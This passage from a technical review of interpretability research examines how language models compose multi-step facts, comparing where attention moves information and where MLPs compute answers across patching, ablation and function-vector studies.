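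This partly supports the idea that the second step can happen too late. It also shows that a late attention sublayer can strongly affect the model's answer to a two-step question without helping to get it right. An experimenter who only measured how strongly late attention influences the prediction could mistake the cause of the error for the mechanism of composition.

To remedy this, Yu and colleagues added connections that let lower layers attend to states from higher layers. On arithmetic tasks, a one-layer transformer with these connections matched an ordinary two-layer one. Adding them also improved four pretrained models on five sets of reasoning problems. *Turbo Connection* (2026) likewise adds connections from higher to lower layers of pretrained models.

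### Attention just past the midpoint

The most direct evidence for a particular set of attention sublayers comes from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*. They studied Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and the smaller OpenAlpaca-3B. In the unembedding readout at the last token, the intermediate answer typically peaked in an earlier layer than the final answer.

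One test of whether the model used the intermediate answer was to change the last token's state so that the readout gave that answer the lowest possible score and left the scores of other words as they were. In layers 15 to 20, this made the correct final answer less likely. Doing the same to randomly chosen words had almost no effect. The intermediate answer therefore contributes to the final answer around the middle of the network, although the edit may also remove related information that the readout doesn't show.

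Li and colleagues next looked for the responsible sublayers by patching from a single-step question. In one example, the model is asked for the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia and answers Italy, his nationality, instead of England, though it can name the home country of association football. They saved the output of one attention or MLP sublayer from the single-step run and inserted it into the failing two-step run. Attention outputs at the last token in layers 18 and 19 raised the probability of the right answer most.

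In Llama-2-7B, these layers lie just past the midpoint, so the result fits the 2023 claim better than most findings on language models. But the saved output comes from a question that needs no composition. Attention at these layers may bring facts about any subject to the last token, whether the prompt names the subject or the model has to infer it. The output may also already contain "England", in which case inserting it gives the model the final answer as well as the intermediate one.

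They also edited the model permanently. Let $k_*$ be what enters the attention sublayer's output matrix $W$ in the failing two-step question, and $v_*$ what leaves it in the single-step question. Their method, CREME, finds a new matrix $\hat W$ that turns the first into the second,

$$\hat W^{\top} k_* = v_*,$$

while changing the matrix's response to unrelated text as little as possible. After the edit, Llama-2-7B ranked the right answer above its earlier mistake in 87.5% of the edited questions, up from 59.5%. For rewordings of those questions, the rate rose from 35.7% to 52.9%.

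One example suggests that the edit can supply the intermediate answer. The model had said that the creator of the fictional detective C. Auguste Dupin was French, evidently confusing the character with the author, Edgar Allan Poe. Li and colleagues corrected this error using a question about the creator's country. The edited model also changed its answer about where the creator died from Paris to Baltimore, which would not have happened if the edit had inserted only "American".

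The edit shows that changing attention at this depth is enough to repair some failures, but the model may not normally perform the second lookup there. The MLPs in later layers still have to turn the corrected information into an answer.

Their error analysis also limits how much timing can explain. Among 200 two-step examples, the model stopped at the intermediate answer in 36%, ignored it and took a shortcut in 12%, and lost it in 15%. In another 14%, it gave a wrong answer related to the intermediate one, such as Los Angeles for the capital of the United States. They traced one case of this last kind to an intermediate answer that emerged only in the final layer, the clearest example of a first step that came too late.

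### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released for general use, answers a two-step question. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin".

They built a more interpretable substitute for the model by replacing its MLP neurons with 30 million *features*, units that are each active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then graphed how the active features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to favour "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

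Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left the Texas features largely unaffected, but the model no longer answered with a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

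The last result is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate answer, since the prompt still contained "Dallas" and nothing that pointed to California. It also shows that the model can use both a staged computation and a shortcut in the same forward pass. It may therefore be too simple to divide questions into those the model solves through an intermediate answer and those it doesn't, even though most questions fit clearly into one of these groups in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

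The example provides little evidence about attention. The substitute model replaces only the MLPs with features and keeps the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model. The graph can therefore show that information about Texas reaches the place where the answer forms, but not how the model computed the attention patterns that moved it there. The example also does not establish that the second step happens in the later half of the model. Lindsey and colleagues chose this case because their method worked on it, and they report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

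### Longer chains

If models resolve one step after another, longer chains should show the intermediate answers in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on MQuAKE, the set of chained questions for which Csordás and colleagues found no rise in depth score. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B and kept only questions on which the model got both the chain and every single step right. For Llama 3 8B, the average first layers were:

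| Steps in the question | First intermediate answer, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In four-step questions, the final answer became readable before the first intermediate answer. To explain this, *Layer-Order Inversion* proposes that early MLPs recall a broad set of possible answers and later attention layers select among them. Disturbing attention in deep layers at the last token lowered the probability of the correct answer, more so for questions with more steps. This is some of the better evidence that late attention matters more when a question has more steps.

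The early final answers are less convincing, because a model asked for a continent or a language can produce plausible candidates before it has worked through the chain, and one of them will sometimes be right. An early readable answer may therefore be a guess. To show that the model has already computed it, a study would need to show that the answer depends on the whole chain at that point. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that Patchscopes gives noisy text in shallow layers, although the inversion for four-step questions persisted after they filtered it.

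### Which facts models can combine

Success also depends heavily on the type of intermediate answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models combined the facts in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. A general shortage of layers would not explain this difference, because both kinds of question have the same number of steps.

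Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), the models tested, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could not combine two invented facts they had learned through fine-tuning, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Because nobody had written about the invented facts before, success with the mixed pairs is strong evidence of composition.

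Larger models have since become much better at answering directly. A forum post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them on questions such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of some element. The best results were:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

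The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that add the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the added numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. The numbers give the model more positions to compute at but no more layers, so any chain of computation from the question to the answer still has to fit into one pass through the layers. The higher scores with the numbers suggest that having too few layers was not the only obstacle. The extra positions might, for example, let the model retrieve several candidate facts in parallel.

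In another of the post's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lookup tables in its prompt. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model correctly answered all of the two- and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step ones. It could therefore chain lookups within one pass, and the harder part was apparently retrieving the right facts from its weights along the way.

GPT-6 Astra handles longer chains still. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, another forum post, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts that demanded an immediate answer. One group of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a city's airport is named, and each version identified the city less directly:

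| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The post puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are rare. It describes Astra as a looped transformer and suggests that looping lets the model return to facts stored in its early layers, as back-patching forces an ordinary model to do. Comparing Astra with Sol can't test this explanation, because the models differ in more than architecture and the post did not examine their internal states. If the explanation is right, Astra's longer chains are not evidence that the later half of the layers has a special ability.

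## Where attention moves information and where MLPs compute

Ramesh and colleagues' revised claim is that attention selects a function and an MLP applies it. This is hard to test with two-step questions, because the model may have to fetch and look up several things in one pass, and it sometimes takes a shortcut. One-step tasks make it easier to see which kind of sublayer does what, and they also provide a control for the original claim.

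### Recalling a single fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva et al. (2023) traced how a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They used about 1,200 sentences that each model completed correctly. To find where information moves, they blocked the last position from attending to chosen words across nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

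Blocking attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position in earlier layers than information about the subject, regardless of their order in the sentence.

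By the time attention moves information from the subject to the last position, the subject's position holds information related to the subject as well as its name. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding readout to the subject's last token, took the top 50 words and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs at this position cut the share by about 88%, whereas zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%. So the early MLPs retrieve many facts about the subject, although completing the sentence requires only one.

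In most cases, attention then picked out that one fact. The output of at least one attention sublayer in GPT-2 ranked the model's answer first among all words in 68.2% of the sentences, while at least one MLP did so in 31.3%. In the subject's own state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the attention sublayers were not just passing on the subject's most prominent attribute.

Biran and colleagues found the reverse in two-step questions, where MLPs promoted the answer to first place more often than attention did. They also used mostly different models, so the extra step may not explain the difference.

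The depth at which this extraction happens matters more for the 2023 claim than which sublayer performs it. GPT-2 needs attention in its middle and upper layers even to recall a single fact, which involves no composition. The small network that Zhang and colleagues trained barely needed late attention to recall a single fact, so it is an unreliable guide to how language models recall facts. If anything, the blocking experiment understates the role of attention, because information may already have moved in layers below the blocked ones.

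*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) examined how the subject reaches the function as its argument. Its main example was the twelve-layer GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". In the readout at the last position, "France" became noticeable in layer 10, and "Paris" overtook it in layer 11.

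They then used path patching to replace the output of one head at a time with its average over prompts about various countries. One head in layer 10 and one in layer 11 contributed most to the right answer. Both attended mainly to the country's name, and the more they attended to it, the more strongly their output pointed towards that name (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90).

To see what the MLPs add, Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP's output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a fixed vector $b_l$:

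$$m_l \approx b_l + \sum_r w_l^r\, a_l^r + w_l\, h_l,$$

where $a_l^r$ is the output of head $r$. In layer 10, the weight on the head that moves the country's name was 0.08. Ten of the other eleven heads had negative weights, the lowest being −0.64, so the MLP mostly cancels what the other heads wrote. The fixed vector in deeper MLPs pushes the residual stream towards the answer, and Lv and colleagues identify this as the step that applies the function.

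This supports the revised claim, but the function it describes is very simple. The intercept $b_l$ comes from a regression over all the prompts, so it is the same for every country and cannot store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. It resembles the single shift from input to answer that Khandelwal and Pavlick found in some two-step tasks. The information that distinguishes one capital from another must come from the other terms, which include the attention outputs.

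Lv and colleagues also found that the final layer lowers the score of the correct answer. Its attention heads add common words, and its MLP pushes the prediction towards an average one. They saw this in every model they tested, up to Llama-2-7B. A final-layer component can therefore have a large effect on the answer without helping to find it.

In some models, early MLPs do not dominate the first stage of this account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the outputs of whole sublayers and found that in models based on Qwen, early attention at the subject's last token contributed more to recall than the MLPs there. Early attention also contributed in DeepSeek models. It might be retrieving facts or only assembling a name from several tokens, and this method can't distinguish the two.

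### Carrying numbers to the last position

Arithmetic fits the revised claim better. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave GPT-J questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" They saved the output of one sublayer at one position while the model answered one question, inserted it into a run on another, and calculated

$$\text{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r)-P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')-P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right].$$

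Here $r$ is the answer to the question that supplied the output, $r'$ is the answer to the question that received it, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the insertion. The measure is large if the insertion moves the model from $r'$ towards $r$.

At the last position, attention had large effects in layers 11 to 18, and MLPs did around layer 20. Each sublayer could be carrying the numbers or the result, since changing the numbers in a sum usually changes the result too. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with pairs of questions that have the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Inserting a sublayer's output from one question into the other should still affect the model's prediction if the output contains the numbers, but not if it contains only the result.

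The effect of attention kept the same profile, peaking at layer 13, but the effect of the MLPs in layers 19 and 20 almost disappeared. In GPT-J, the share of the total MLP effect that came from MLPs at the last position in the later half of the model fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. Three other models showed similar falls. Attention thus moves the numbers, and later MLPs write the result. Few other studies come as close to comparing a function's inputs with its output.

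The need to produce a number also doesn't fully explain the late MLPs' role. Their share was 8.7% when the model only had to find a number in the prompt, as in "Paul has 4 apples and 7 pens. How many pens does Paul have?", and 4.2% for factual questions.

The evidence is weaker for two-step sums. GPT-J answered fewer than 10% of three-number questions correctly, so Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Pythia 2.8B until it reached about 40%. Fine-tuning raised the late MLPs' share from 13.5% to 24.7%, but their share was still 13.6% when the result stayed the same. These MLPs may therefore carry information about the numbers as well as the result.

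Mamidanna and colleagues showed that two layers of information transfer can be enough for three-number sums, using a restricted version of Llama-3-8B that reads the numbers only in layers 16 and 17 of 32. They also tested whether the unrestricted model needs those layers by blocking the last position from attending to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Doing this in layer 16 caused a large drop in performance on every arithmetic task, and doing it in layer 17 reduced performance on all but two.

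This requires very few of the 64 heads in the two layers. After the researchers removed the 59 least important, the restricted model still scored 95.5% on three-number sums. Three of the remaining five heads each attend to a different number. The heads for the second and third numbers are in layer 16, and the head for the first is in layer 17.

If these heads are the main route, the last position can't hold the sum of the first two numbers before layer 17. No head needs a partial sum before it can move the next number. The MLPs above could still add the numbers one after another. The correct result was regularly among the readout's top three words from about layer 25, which leaves several layers for adding them in sequence.

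So the essential transfer happens around the midpoint, but only for plainly stated sums, even though skipping later attention had made arithmetic collapse in Llemma. The restricted model solved every problem worded like "The sum of 5 and 7 is" that the full model had solved. But it solved only 0.5% of those about two people's cookies and 0.1% of additions written as Python code. Such prompts need more exchange between tokens, but that exchange may happen in early layers, which the restrictions also affect.

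Older models are less efficient. In GPT-J, the best comparable version read the numbers over eight layers, starting at layer 10, and solved only 65% of the two-number additions that the full model solved. These layers are nearly the same ones in which Stolfo and colleagues found that attention matters, although the two studies used different interventions.

### Functions that the prompt demonstrates

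In the tasks so far, a word in the prompt, such as "capital" or "plus", names the function. A model can also infer the function from examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that carry information about which function to apply. They gave GPT-J examples with shuffled answers, so that the task was unclear. They then replaced one head's output with its average over correctly matched examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

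The ten heads with the largest effects were mostly in the early-middle layers. Adding up their average outputs $\bar a_r^{\,t}$ for a task $t$ gives a *function vector*,

$$v_t = \sum_{r \in \text{top heads}} \bar a_r^{\,t}.$$

Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, using prompts that contained a word but no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the larger Llama 2 70B, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only words that the model gets right when given ten examples.

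This is causal evidence that attention selects the function, which the attention maps of Ramesh and colleagues could not provide. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so later layers must process it. The layers above the insertion contain both attention and MLPs, so the experiment does not show that the MLPs do this processing.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors can be combined. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might copy the first item, copy the last item or name the capital of the first. They combined the vectors for these tasks to request the capital of the last item:

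$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}.$$

The results for GPT-J varied widely:

| Task for the last item in the list | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector taken from examples | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| name a country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| name the company behind a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
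| give the plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| give the opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

Remarkably, simply adding vectors can work better than giving examples of the full task. But the combinations always pair selecting a position with changing a word, and these steps can happen in either order. For example, the capital of the last country in a list is also the last item in the list of capitals. The permutation and lookup table in the 2023 study could also be applied in either order, and they were the only pair that networks reliably learned to combine in a single pass. Adding the vectors for "opposite" and "French" would be a harder test, because the model would have to translate the opposite rather than the original word.

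Function vectors may also be less general than these results suggest. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that they tend to work only when taken from key tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and could not get them to work in Gemma 3 models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) again used GPT-J and chose heads without patching, by measuring how far each head's output on a task differs from its average output on ordinary text.

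### Roles first, words later

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which late attention has a more specific role. They gave Llama-3-70B two examples of a pattern of random words, either ABA or ABB, and asked it to complete a third. After the ABA examples "pen cup pen" and "dog sky dog", for instance, "hat sun" should continue with "hat". The model was right 95% of the time.

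To separate a word's role from its identity, they patched states between two prompts:

- ABA: pen cup pen, dog sky dog, hat sun → hat
- ABB: cup pen pen, sky dog dog, sun hat → hat

The two examples end in the same words in both prompts, and the correct answer is also the same. But the final "pen" repeats the first word of its example in the ABA prompt and the second word in the ABB prompt. If a state from the ABB prompt encodes which of the two words is repeated, inserting it into the ABA prompt should make the model answer "sun", which is wrong for both original prompts.

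Patching had this effect in early layers at the last word of each example, and in intermediate layers at the end of the prompt. A separate test, which swapped the last two words but kept the rule, identified later heads that carry the word itself. Yang and colleagues propose that early heads label each word with its role, intermediate heads predict which role comes next, and late heads fetch the word with that role. The attention patterns match this description.

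Here, as in two-step recall, the late fetch depends on an earlier result. The late heads also write the answer themselves, because the right word is already in the prompt and needs no further lookup.

Yang and colleagues then removed heads of each type, starting with those that had the largest patching effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three types. When they instead removed the heads with the smallest effects from the same layers, it fell to zero only once almost every head was gone. They chose these control heads for their lack of effect, so randomly chosen heads would have been a stricter test. They also measured the damage only on this task, so the late heads might be just as necessary for copying a word when there is no rule to work out.

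The intermediate heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. Scores for the two types correlate at 0.82, while scores for intermediate heads and ordinary induction heads correlate at only 0.13. So the heads that select a function also take part in a computation with several stages. These stages have no fixed depth. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found three heads that behave like the early type in the first layer of another model.

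### Removing a few heads or the group they belong to

Most of these studies identify a small set of important heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows how misleading it can be to remove only those. Wang measured how well the directions in which each head writes match the directions that later heads read. If $W$ is the writer's output matrix and $R$ the reader's input matrix, the score is

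$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}.$$

Wang then grouped heads with unusually strong connections. In GPT-2 small, one group of 30 heads contained the five heads that behaved most like induction heads.

To test the group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. An intact model predicts the copy far better than the original, and the table shows how much of this benefit disappears when each set of heads outputs only its average:

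| Model | Heads in the group | Five induction heads removed | Rest of the group removed | Whole group removed | As many random heads from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

Removing only the five induction heads from GPT-2 medium barely reduces copying, evidently because the rest of the group compensates. The same happens within the group in GPT-2 small. Removing the head that labels each token with the one before it reduces copying by 1.9%, and removing the 24 other supporting heads reduces it by 13.5%, but removing all 25 reduces it by 72.9%.

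In the arithmetic experiment, five heads were nearly enough for three-number sums, but the model's other routes between tokens had already been blocked. In the full model, other heads may do the same job, so removing those five would not necessarily cause the same collapse.

Larger removals are less specific, though. The group in Pythia 2.8B contains 43% of the model's heads. In GPT-2 small, removing the whole group also raised the loss on ordinary text more than five times as much as removing the induction heads did. In a sixth model, GPT-Neo, removing random heads destroyed most of the copying benefit, so that model provides little evidence about the group.

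Every group in GPT-2 small spans at least eight of the twelve layers, so removing the later half of the attention sublayers would take out part of each group and leave its early heads without the later heads that use their output. Because copying is a single lookup, Wang's results don't show which heads composition needs. But they suggest that the midpoint of a network is not a natural boundary for testing composition.

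### Where the division of labour breaks down

The studies agree more about the order of events than about which component applies the function:

| Task and model | Study | Where information moves | Where the model produces the answer | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single facts, GPT-2 (48 layers) | Geva and colleagues | middle and upper layers, relation before subject | mostly in upper attention, after early MLPs retrieve attributes | blocked attention, zeroed sublayers, readout |
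| capitals, GPT-2 small (12 layers) | Lv and colleagues | layers 10 and 11 | an attention head in layer 10 and deep MLPs | path patching, readout, regression |
| two-number arithmetic, GPT-J (28 layers) | Stolfo and colleagues | layers 11 to 18 | MLPs in layers 19 and 20 | patching, with a control for the result |
| three-number sums, Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | Mamidanna and colleagues | layers 16 and 17 | last position, readable from about layer 25 | restricted attention, removed heads, readout |
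| tasks shown by examples, GPT-J (28 layers) | Todd and colleagues | early-middle layers | later layers, component unknown | patching, added vectors |
| ABA and ABB rules, Llama-3-70B (80 layers) | Yang and colleagues | early layers for roles, late layers for words | late attention | patching, removed heads |

Factual recall fits this division least well, because some attention heads store associations between subjects and answers themselves. Geva and colleagues multiplied the matrices of individual heads by the model's word embeddings to see which words each head would promote for a given subject. When attention extracted the answer, at least one head's matrices alone ranked it among the top ten words in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, these associations involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most active heads stored hundreds of them.

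Lv and colleagues found a layer 10 head in GPT-2 small that moves the name of the country to the last position. Its matrices also map a country's input embedding to the names of capitals, so the head fetches the argument and partly applies the function in the same operation, which the transformer architecture allows. The head is largely inactive in tasks that don't involve countries.

MLPs can also help attention select which information to move. Wang ranked the neurons in GPT-2 small's MLPs by how strongly they connect to the five induction heads. Holding the top 1,000 neurons (2.7% of the total) at their average output removed 19.5% of the copying benefit, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Doing the same to only the top 100 removed less than 1%, so this support comes from many neurons with small individual effects.
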